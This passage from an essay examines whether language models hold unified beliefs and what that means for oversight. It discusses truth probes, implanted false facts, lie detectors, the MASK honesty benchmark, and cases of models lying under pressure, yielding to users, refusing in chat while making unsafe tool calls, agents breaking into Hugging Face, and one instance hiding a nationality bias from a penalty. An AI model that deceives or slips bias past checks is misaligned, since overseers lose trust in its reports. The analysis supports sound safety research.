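Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, uniformity is the closest to the question of unity. They include it partly for practical reasons, since researchers could hardly use a representation that worked differently for every subject. They allow that a model which tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense. Those beliefs could all be consistent, and a model that used one format throughout could still contradict itself. A lack of uniformity is therefore evidence that a model stores truth in several formats, but we need other evidence to show that the contents conflict.

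### Reading truth from activations

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations. As the model reads a statement, the probe takes the activations *h* at one layer and computes a score:

*w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*h*<sub>n</sub> + *b*

The probe classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. Training sets the number *b* and the list of numbers *w*, which defines a direction in the space of activations. If the probe works, true statements lie further along this "truth direction" than false ones.

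Early results made probes look more reliable than they were. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy, but their test statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth along different directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

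*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the problem with negation depends on the layer. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes for plain statements were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on the negated versions, ranking the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, they worked well on negated statements too.

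A score near 0 differs from guessing because the probe detects the right information but gives the opposite answer. One explanation is that the early layers link Paris to the capital of France before they process the word "not". If so, the reversal comes from the model being partway through working out its answer, not from a second, conflicting belief.

Researchers also disagree about whether different subjects share a truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most transferred poorly to the others. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But a similarity below 0.5 isn't necessarily close to orthogonal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero, so a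 pair at 0.4 would have a lot in common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer. On exam questions, its probes trained on simple factual statements did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They then removed the directions that all five kinds shared and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe still worked on its own kind of truth but performed close to chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and specialised truth directions.

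The probes did much worse when the model changed its answers to match a user's opinion. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and maths questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an opinion. Llama sometimes switched to the user's answer. Probes for ordinary truths barely distinguished these cases from ones where Llama kept its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on this kind of case was nearly perfect, so something inside the model differed. But that probe might have been detecting whether Llama had switched to the user's answer, not whether its answer was false.

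Ordinary truth probes did better on these cases in the base model, the version not yet trained to be an assistant. Using four of the five kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.74 for the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 for the assistant. The training that made the model a more useful assistant also made its representation of truth less uniform, so we shouldn't assume that every step in a model's development makes it more unified.

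Being able to read a truth direction doesn't show that the model uses it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model along its specialised directions, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one rose by about 5% on average. Pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. This might mean that the model relies on several specialised records of truth and has no general one. But the effects are small. The test also contained only factual questions, whereas the general direction partly reflected cases where the model had given in to a user. Pushing along the direction specific to those cases lowered the odds even more.

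### Truth that changes during a conversation

A truth direction can also stop tracking the truth partway through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them, including one in which it discussed its own consciousness and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

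For each question they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the results. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later change places, it contributes −5. Over the conversations, the total for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the total for questions about the topic under discussion became negative. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way:

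| Questions | With no conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's own identity | 90% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma was playing a role rather than changing its mind. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's results swung back and forth with the speaker. A story that was clearly science fiction had much less effect. If they are right, the probe measures what is true according to the character who is speaking, which usually matches the facts because that character is usually a truthful assistant.

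Neither reading provides an example of two parts that disagree. The probe's results and the model's answers moved in the same direction, so each instance was fairly self-consistent at any given moment. But the results are evidence against the weights holding a single set of beliefs that stays fixed in every conversation. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and slight in the 4B version. Greater capability may therefore make a model's internal record of truth depend more on context, although the smallest model may simply have followed the conversation less well.

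Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the model had been given the answer, so they couldn't easily check whether the states they found would have influenced its choice.

### Facts that researchers implant

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their most successful method was to have a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook extracts and other documents that took the claim for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

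The retrained model applied the belief in many kinds of tasks. It used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it took the higher temperature into account when it discussed safety in commercial kitchens or estimated bakeries' spending on oven maintenance. It usually defended the claim when another model pointed out contradictions. A false law of gravity even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. None of this would happen if each task drew on a separate set of facts.

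Two other methods worked less well. When Slocum and colleagues wrote the false fact into the model's instructions, the model used the fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing selected weights directly often changed how the model treated one consequence of the fact but not the others.

The gravity results also include the case in these studies that most resembles the delivery robot. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find what was false in a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false. The model may have had two records of gravity and used different ones for different tasks.

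But one uncertain belief could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the model gave the false law a 60% chance of being true and every other claim in the text a 95% chance. It would use the law in its calculations because it thought the law was more likely right than wrong. If asked to find the mistake, it would still choose the law, because it was less sure of the law than of any other claim. A single transcript of each task isn't enough to tell one uncertain belief from two conflicting records.

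Probes don't help much here either, because they can classify a claim as true even when the model will soon abandon it. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were wildly implausible. The results were similar when the false fact came from instructions, even though the model tended to abandon those beliefs when challenged.

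Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained probes to find any direction that separated the false facts from true statements. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe succeeded, the model may not have doubted the fact, because synthetic documents use more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe might have detected traces of that wording.

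The method worked better in larger models, which is modest evidence that more capable models connect a new fact to more of what they do. However, Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, not whole systems of belief.

### Parallel paths and competing answers

Other studies have found separate mechanisms working on a single problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network roughly estimated the total, another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got its answer, the model instead described the standard school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

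The two paths are modules in a loose sense, but they don't conflict, because they handle different parts of the sum and contribute to one answer. The model's explanation does conflict with what it did, but this looks more like ignorance than two conflicting beliefs. If a cyclist gives a completely wrong explanation of how she balances, it doesn't follow that some part of her believes the right one. Similarly, the paths that add the numbers need not represent how addition works.

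Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they report that this reasoning often resembles a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise. One voice proposes a solution, another objects, and they eventually settle on an answer. But all the voices write into the same context, and each can draw on everything the others have written. They are more like a woman who argues both sides of a question in her diary before she decides than like the robot's speech part, which never receives the road feed.

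Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, followed a similar contest through a model's activations. In one prompt, they claimed that the artist George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he worked. The correct answer is Paris. As the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or London. The more often a city came up across layers and positions, the more dominant they considered the belief that Auriol worked there.

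They found that both answers were present at once and that the prompt affected the balance between them. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer led by 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt contained a false claim, the false answer led by 0.35. This lead was larger when the claim came from an encyclopedia than when it came from an anonymous Reddit post.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the answers carried in its internal states. They added a state carrying the losing answer back into the model's activations as it reasoned. The balance of probability between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These figures count any shift in that direction, however small, so they don't show how often the model changed its answer.

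Counting an answer as a belief because it appears in a model's activations is a thin notion of belief, since a model explaining why the answer "London" is wrong will also have London in its activations. Averaging over the whole chain of reasoning reduces this problem but may not remove it. Competition between answers also isn't a stable conflict if the model settles on one, just as jurors often lean one way and then the other before they reach a verdict. Disunity would require each answer to keep controlling some part of the model's behaviour after the reasoning was over.

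### Experts that share one stream

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them will process each token. Because of the name, some readers may expect these models to have divided minds, like a panel of specialists who might disagree.

Beckmann and Butlin explain why the experts are not separate in the way that matters. As a token passes through a model, a single list of numbers, called the residual stream, represents it, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Every expert reads from the same stream and writes its results back, and all tokens share the same attention layers. An expert can therefore use whatever earlier layers have written, and later layers can use whatever it adds.

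The experts in a mixture-of-experts model each have their own weights, so one could in principle store a fact that another lacks. That fact would reach the residual stream only when the router selected that expert. But the router selects experts again for each token in each layer, so no single expert handles a whole task such as booking ferries. If the model has conflicting beliefs, a list of its experts won't show where those beliefs are.

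### A workspace that many processes can use

The strongest evidence that information comes together inside a model is Anthropic's work on what it calls a global workspace. The idea comes from neuroscience, where it describes how the brain might make a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something with the same function.

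They found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. If *J* is the table and Δ*h* is a small change in a model's activations, the change in its output is approximately

*J* × Δ*h*

The lens averages these effects over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). It therefore picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to mention them. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate it in a band of intermediate layers. They helped develop the neuroscientific theory behind the work, and Anthropic's researchers revised the report partly in response to their questions.

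According to Anthropic, once the concept of France is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Many processes can use this one representation, so they don't each need their own copy. The J-space also carries the intermediate steps when the model reasons without writing anything down.

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether the model depended on this space by preventing Claude from using it. Claude still conversed normally, but it lost the abilities that Anthropic describes as higher-order cognitive functions. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the representations help produce these abilities, not just that they occur alongside them.

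In the same experiment, Claude could speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without the J-space. This is a little like Fodor's picture of the mind, in which many automatic processes surround a central system that can draw on all of them. Two conflicting facts about the ferry could remain in the weights as long as each was simple enough to recall directly. They could be compared only if some task brought both into the J-space at once.

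Processes in a model can share a concept without sharing a belief. Every process could have access to the idea of the ferry, while the one that gives advice and the one that makes bookings each add a different claim about lorries. The workspace makes it possible for a model to reconcile its beliefs, but the experiments with it don't establish how often this happens.

### Narrow training with broad effects

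Training one part of a model can change the others, which should not happen if the parts were sealed off from one another. In work on emergent misalignment, researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing computer code with security flaws, and the models began to behave maliciously in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as a broadly coherent "evil" persona.

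They think this happens because of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that shift its character across many subjects. Training on insecure code seems to move the model along such a direction because that is an easy way to make harmful code more likely, and the move also changes everything else that depends on that direction. These directions do better on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of uniformity and use than the truth directions that Ying and colleagues tested.

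This is good evidence that some of the same things guide a model's coding and its conversation. But the two share a disposition, which can be the same throughout a model even if beliefs differ between its parts. A new owner might make every department of a firm ruthless while sales and billing still kept separate customer lists. The result is therefore stronger evidence against separate goals than against separate beliefs.

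### Two beliefs or one belief with two outlets

Researchers could test which explanation is right for the ferry by changing the record behind the model's advice and checking whether its bookings change. They could then change the record behind its bookings and check whether its advice changes.

| What the researchers change | If one belief guides both | If there are two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The record behind the advice | Advice and bookings change | Only advice changes |
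| The record behind the bookings | Advice and bookings change | Only bookings change |
| A habit that affects only advice | Only advice changes | Only advice changes |

The last row is easy to misread, because a change to a habit of speech can look like a change to a separate belief. The researchers can tell the two apart by asking related questions. If they have changed the model's belief that the ferry takes lorries, the model should also stop telling drivers to arrive early for loading and start suggesting other routes. If they have changed only a habit, the change will probably affect only one kind of sentence.

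The researchers would also need to change the model's weights, because the advice and the bookings happen in separate conversations, and a change to the activations in one can't reach the other. But Slocum and colleagues found that direct edits to weights often alter only one consequence of a fact, so if an edit failed to spread, the editing method might be the reason.

For comparison, suppose the researchers make the same kind of edit to facts on which the model's advice and bookings already agree. Suppose also that, on average, these edits change the advice in 50% of conversations and the bookings in 40% of jobs, so the effect on bookings is 0.8 times the effect on advice. If the ratio for the ferry is also about 0.8, the model probably uses one record for both, and the mismatch arises between that record and what the model says. If the ratio is 0.1, the advice depends on something that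 hardly affects the bookings.

They would still need the reverse edit, because the bookings might not depend on any belief about the ferry. The model might send lorries by another route just because that route is cheaper. The case for two beliefs is strong if a second edit makes the model start booking lorries onto the ferry without changing its advice, and if each edit also changes the related answers or plans that it should.

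The researchers could also copy the activations for the ferry from a booking job into a conversation with a driver. If the model then warned the driver that the ferry doesn't take lorries, the process that gives advice could evidently use the booking record but didn't normally receive it. Similarly, the robot's speech part could use the road feed but doesn't normally receive it. A failed transfer would be harder to interpret, because the two processes might store the same kind of information in different formats.

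Slocum and colleagues' gravity model would be a good first subject, because it already treats the same law differently in different tasks. If it has one uncertain belief, an edit that makes the false law seem more probable to the model should make it both more likely to use the law in calculations and less likely to call it an error. If it has two beliefs, researchers should be able to strengthen the one it uses in calculations without changing how often it identifies the law as false.

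## What a divided mind would mean for alignment and oversight

Suppose researchers have made those edits to the ferry model, which tells lorry drivers to take a ferry that it never books for lorries. If a single belief guides both its advice and its bookings, the model tells drivers something it believes to be false, which looks like a lie. If two separate beliefs guide them, the advice is sincere, but the drivers still go to the wrong dock.

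Some AI safety tools depend on the system having beliefs. A lie detector looks for signs that a system is stating something it believes to be false, and an honesty benchmark compares what a system says with what it believes. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To recognise it, an overseer has to know what the system believes, what it expects the other person to believe, and what it wants.

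Other oversight tools don't require knowing what a model believes. A test of accuracy compares answers with the facts, and a program that blocks payments above a limit checks only the amount. Developers can measure flattery from behaviour alone and train a model to do less of it. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because behavioural tests may not reveal it.

### When a falsehood is a deception

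To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these yet, because simpler explanations for a model's behavior are hard to rule out.

One such explanation is reflex. Unlike a poker player who bluffs, a stick insect that looks like a twig or an opossum that plays dead needs no idea of what its enemy is thinking. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, is harder to classify. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that is some evidence of a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name, and need not want Alice to believe anything.

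Role-play is another possibility. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent after a security breach, and the President asked whether the documents were safe. Gemini said they were, and added stage directions about snapping to attention. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but the question may have made the scene seem less real.

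A context can also change what a model believes, as apparently happened when Gemini's instructions said it was Qwen. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always ended scenes like the one with the President, but not its claim to be Qwen. An observer who assumes that Gemini still believes its usual answer would call that claim a lie, but it may have been an honest mistake.

If beliefs belong to instances or characters, researchers have to choose whose belief counts before they can label anything a lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the model's default assistant in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a study of lie-detecting probes. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A character's answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as a helpful assistant. They chose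 this definition for safety, because a reader gets the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it. This is sensible, but it makes the default assistant the believer by definition.

Most earlier probes did well when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from a character. A probe could do this just by detecting the character's instructions, so von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The AUROC of another, which reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

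Some of these probes had apparently learned to detect obedience. In a further test, researchers told the model to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer, scored about 0.98 both with and without shared instructions.

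So a model playing another character can still carry a readable record of what the assistant would say. This record may not last, because von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, and Lampinen and colleagues found that truth directions can reverse over a longer conversation. Even an overseer who could read the assistant's belief perfectly wouldn't know from it which belief controls the model's bookings.

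### Finding a belief in an algorithm

A detector that works on a model's internals also needs something in them to measure. "The model is deceiving the user" describes beliefs and aims, while the weights and activations carry out an algorithm. The simplest link between the two would be one internal variable for each mental state, such as a number that rises whenever the model decides to refuse a request.

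Deceiving somebody might involve several simpler states, such as a representation of what the listener knows, a prediction of how she will react, and a goal. An AI model might have several overlapping versions of each. Or the deception might consist only in how the whole system works. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who is shown a university's colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor wrongly expects the university to be another building, and a researcher who searches a network for a separate part that is its deception may be making the same mistake.

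Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether models have a consistent mechanism for deception. They expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate, specialised mechanisms. A divided mind would make deception even harder to detect, because a detector trained on one part's deceptions could miss another's.

An optimist can reply that some states do have simple links, and that each link researchers find is useful even if other states lack one. Refusal is the best-known example. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction made models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

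In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for this direction in five open models and tested whether it also controls how a model uses tools, such as a program that sends money. In all five, a weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe tool use, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. But restoring the signal to its level in ordinary chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe actions in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, it eliminated 90%, but almost always because the model stopped using the tool at all.

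Removing the direction made two of the models refuse more often. In four of the five models, the chosen direction failed a standard check that removing it barely changes answers to harmless requests, so a better-chosen direction might give more control. The optimist is right that a partial link can be useful, since an overseer can treat a weak refusal signal as a warning, but the link between a single direction and refusal, the best-known of the simple links, is more complicated once models can act.

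### What an honesty score measures

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the truth and says something else is lying.

Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times, and yes-or-no claims get two further questions on related details. A second language model works out what position each answer takes. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief *B*. The model has lied if it takes a clear position *S* under pressure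 and *S* ≠ *B*. The honesty score is

1 − (number of lies / number of examples)

Among the models tested in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Those models are now old, so the method matters more here than the ranking.

If a model's neutral answers conflict, MASK records that it has no belief, so its answer cannot count as a lie. This can raise the honesty score of a divided or merely erratic model. Suppose two models each lie in 30% of the cases where they have a clear belief. If one has a clear belief in 90 of 100 examples and the other in 60, they tell 27 and 18 lies and get honesty scores of 73% and 82%. Ren and colleagues also calculate rates that leave out examples without a consistent belief, which removes this advantage. They found that larger models'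 neutral answers passed the consistency checks more often.

The benchmark has a deeper limitation for anyone worried about disunity, which is that both *S* and *B* are things the model says. It leaves out what the model would do. The delivery robot, which always says the bridge is open and always drives around it, would get a perfect score:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Route | MASK's result |
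|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Avoids the bridge | Honest |
| Closed | Open | Avoids the bridge | Lie |
| Open | Closed | Avoids the bridge | Lie |

The second row looks most like deception, because the neutral answer matches the route and the answer under pressure doesn't. In the third row, the answer under pressure, the supposed lie, is the only one that matches what the robot does. Pressure may have brought up a different fragment, as the line-up and the sketch did for the witness.

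There is some evidence that GPT-4o's lies weren't like this. After it had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its answer matched MASK's classification in 84% of cases. So the belief it had expressed in neutral conversations was usually still available, as it should be if both answers draw on one record, though this evidence, too, consists only of what the model said.

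*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that in one of MASK's six types of example, the instructions supply the facts and no belief is elicited. The secret service agent example is of this type. MASK in effect treats Gemini as believing there had been a breach because its instructions described one.

MASK can also miss deception because it checks only one claim per example. Smith and colleagues describe a model that worked for a church with a rodent problem. The model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, which was the claim being checked, but made up a reassurance that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the response as honest. Such errors matter more when deciding whether a particular answer was a lie than when comparing models.

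*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' honesty on MASK with how often they won as the impostor in a multi-step game. The correlation was −0.16 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45. The game also rewards skill at deceiving, which an honest model might have. A more direct test would take the claims MASK already uses and give the model a task that depends on each one.

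### Corrections that miss a part

When developers find a dangerous mistake, they usually train the model not to repeat it. In a divided system, this training might change only the part that made the mistake. If the delivery company trains its robot to stop saying the bridge is open, the route planner will remain unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues found a gap of this kind in how models refuse harmful requests. They wrote matching requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version for ordinary chat and another for a model with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. Qwen3 14B refused 75 of every 100 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call for 39 of those 75, and for 54 of the 100 overall. An overseer who read only the chats would have thought the model much safer than it was.

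The share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% to 52% across the five models. Size didn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 23%, less than half that of the much smaller Qwen. Explicit safety instructions narrowed the gap between refusal and action in all five models but didn't close it.

These refusals and tool calls came from separate conversations. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a starker case, in which a model refuses in its reply but carries out the forbidden action anyway. This is closer to what the robot does, because the words and the action come from a single instance.

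Neither study shows that a model has two beliefs about whether a request is harmful. The model may have one belief and a habit of refusing that it learned mostly from text. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the requests given to models with tools also named the tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Either way, the developer's practical problem is that the correction worked in conversation but failed elsewhere.

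Corrections don't always stay so narrow. In research on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code changed how models behaved in unrelated conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will spread or that it won't, and has to test it on kinds of task that the training left out. If a model passes 300 tests chosen at random from one kind of task, its failure rate on that kind is probably below 1%, but its failure rate on untested kinds could be much higher.

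### Sincere reports from the wrong part

If an overseer asked the delivery robot whether it believes the bridge is open, it would say yes, because its speech part treats the bridge as open even though its planner treats it as closed. A lie detector that read only the speech part would correctly find no lie. One that read the planner would report a lie, although no part of the robot intended to deceive. To interpret either result, the overseer has to know which part the detector was reading and what that part controls.

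Some of the best evidence that a person is being deceptive is an action that contradicts what they claim to believe. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses gives observers little evidence of this kind. If it makes two contradictory statements, neither is better evidence of what it really believes. They hope studying models that use tools will help.

Comparing a system's words with its actions should help an overseer detect lying, but a mismatch is weaker evidence if the system might be divided, because a divided system would also produce one. An overseer can better distinguish lying from disunity by changing what the listener knows. Suppose a system tells a customer that a closed bridge is open, and she replies that she can see the barriers. A liar then has a reason to change its story or admit the truth, while a divided system whose speech part relies on an outdated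 town guide may keep giving the same answer.

Promises raise the same problem as reports. A model's promise to stop making a certain kind of booking may be sincere and still have no effect on the process that makes bookings. Before relying on a promise, the overseer needs evidence that the model usually does what it says it will do.

### Accidents without a plan

Some people find an incoherent superintelligence reassuring because they expect its failures to look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives this expectation some support, since it found that capable models' errors became more random the longer they worked. Disunity could also be reassuring, because parts that interfere with each other might fail to carry out a harmful plan.

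The accidents would also differ, because errors due to disunity repeat across copies of a system, while random errors usually happen on different occasions in each copy. If a company had 10,000 robots of the same design across the country, they would miss every one of its customers who waited on a closed bridge. This repetition makes the fault easier to find, but the fault can do a great deal of damage before anyone finds it.

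Either kind of accident can be large. If each job independently carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over 50,000 jobs is 1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup>, or more than 99%.

A more basic objection is that a system that is good at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is coherent. A logging company can clear a forest while its sales and billing departments disagree about who its customers are, because the disagreement doesn't affect the logging. Soares is willing to attribute an objective even to a messy system for much the same reason. In a real example, the break-in at Hugging Face succeeded even though hundreds of the agents never joined in.

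Disunity might still prevent harm that takes hundreds of steps, if any part of the system could spoil any step. But many of the jobs that developers are training systems to do also take hundreds of steps, and a system too divided to carry out a long harmful plan would probably be too divided for much of this work. Disunity would protect people only if the parts worked together on useful tasks but obstructed each other on harmful ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

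### Goals that belong to no part

Developers often describe alignment as making a system's goals match what people want, which assumes that the system as a whole has goals. Drexler's three voting services have no consistent goal as a group. A developer could give each service a better ranking or change the voting rule, but the group has no ranking that she could correct directly.

Giving every part an acceptable goal might not be enough either. Suppose one part of the delivery robot tries to arrive on time and another tries to save its battery. Both may prefer a shortcut through a playground, because neither has the goal of keeping the children safe. A reviewer who examined one part at a time could easily overlook that missing goal.

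Even a single reply can be hard to explain by a single goal. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about altering a virus, told it that a correct answer would help somebody build a bioweapon, and asked for only a letter. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to admit. They think Gemma's aim of refusing conflicted with its aim of following the format instruction. One agent can compromise between two aims, so this isn't evidence of separate parts. But to predict Gemma's next answer, we would need to know how it trades those aims off.

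There is also evidence that some values carry over from one task to another. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly different models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often under pressure. Both measurements came from what models wrote, so a developer would still have to check whether the same preference predicts what the models do with tools.

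### Reading the messages between parts

Division could also make a system easier to oversee. If it consists of separate services, as Drexler proposes, they have to send one another requests and results that people can read. The parts of a single network exchange activations, which are much harder to interpret. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face sent one another messages that were far easier to read than the same planning would have been inside one network.

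One person would need about 29 working weeks to read those agents' 70,000 messages and files, at a minute each. Software could do most of the reading, but the overseer would then depend on the software's judgement.

Messages that look harmless can also do harm. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which one instance of a model summarised loan applications and another decided whether to approve them. The researchers deliberately rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, but penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The first instance learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which let the second favour the rewarded ones. A reader might find nothing wrong with any one summary, and would see the bias only by comparing summaries of similar applicants from different countries.

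Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the first instance was planning to hide information or had only learned to write more harshly about some nationalities. They think the second is more likely, though the rejected applicants are equally badly off in both cases.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole without any bias in their training. Suppose a delivery company has one service that records when customers are on holiday, so that parcels don't pile up on their doorsteps, and another that publishes each street's delivery schedule, so that people know when to expect a van. Once the second service starts using the first one's dates, it publishes messages such as "no deliveries to number 14 until the 20th". The message is accurate and both services are working as intended, but burglars can now tell which houses are empty.

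Testing each service separately would not reveal this. Twenty services form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The overseer can instead test the complete product in realistic conditions, then use the messages to find where a failure began.

### What to do under each view

An overseer's best approach depends partly on which of the four views is right. Two are predictions about how capable minds will develop and two are about what it takes to have a belief, so she may have to act on more than one.

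If capable minds stay modular, overseers should start by mapping what information reaches each part of the system and which actions each part controls. When a fact changes, they should update every part that keeps its own copy. They should also avoid inferring what one part treats as true from another part's output.

If AI systems become more unified as they become more capable, interviews, honesty scores and probes should become more reliable, and corrections should spread further through the system. But a wrong goal would also spread further, and more of the system would work towards it. Overseers should therefore measure how closely each new model's actions match what it says, and look harder for wrong goals as the match improves.

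On the view that a whole can hold beliefs whatever its parts do, she can keep describing the system as having beliefs for as long as that description predicts its behaviour. She should list the kinds of task where the description has worked, because a change in the mix of tasks can make it much less accurate, as happened with the delivery robot. Before relying on the description in a new kind of situation, she also needs some evidence about how the system works, as Shah's objection implies.

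If beliefs belong to parts, contexts or characters, an evaluator's report that "the model believes the ferry takes lorries" is incomplete. The evaluator should write instead that the model treats this as true when it advises drivers as the ordinary assistant. She should also repeat important tests with different instructions and characters. Anyone who sells her a lie detector should be able to tell her which part, context or character the detected beliefs belong to.

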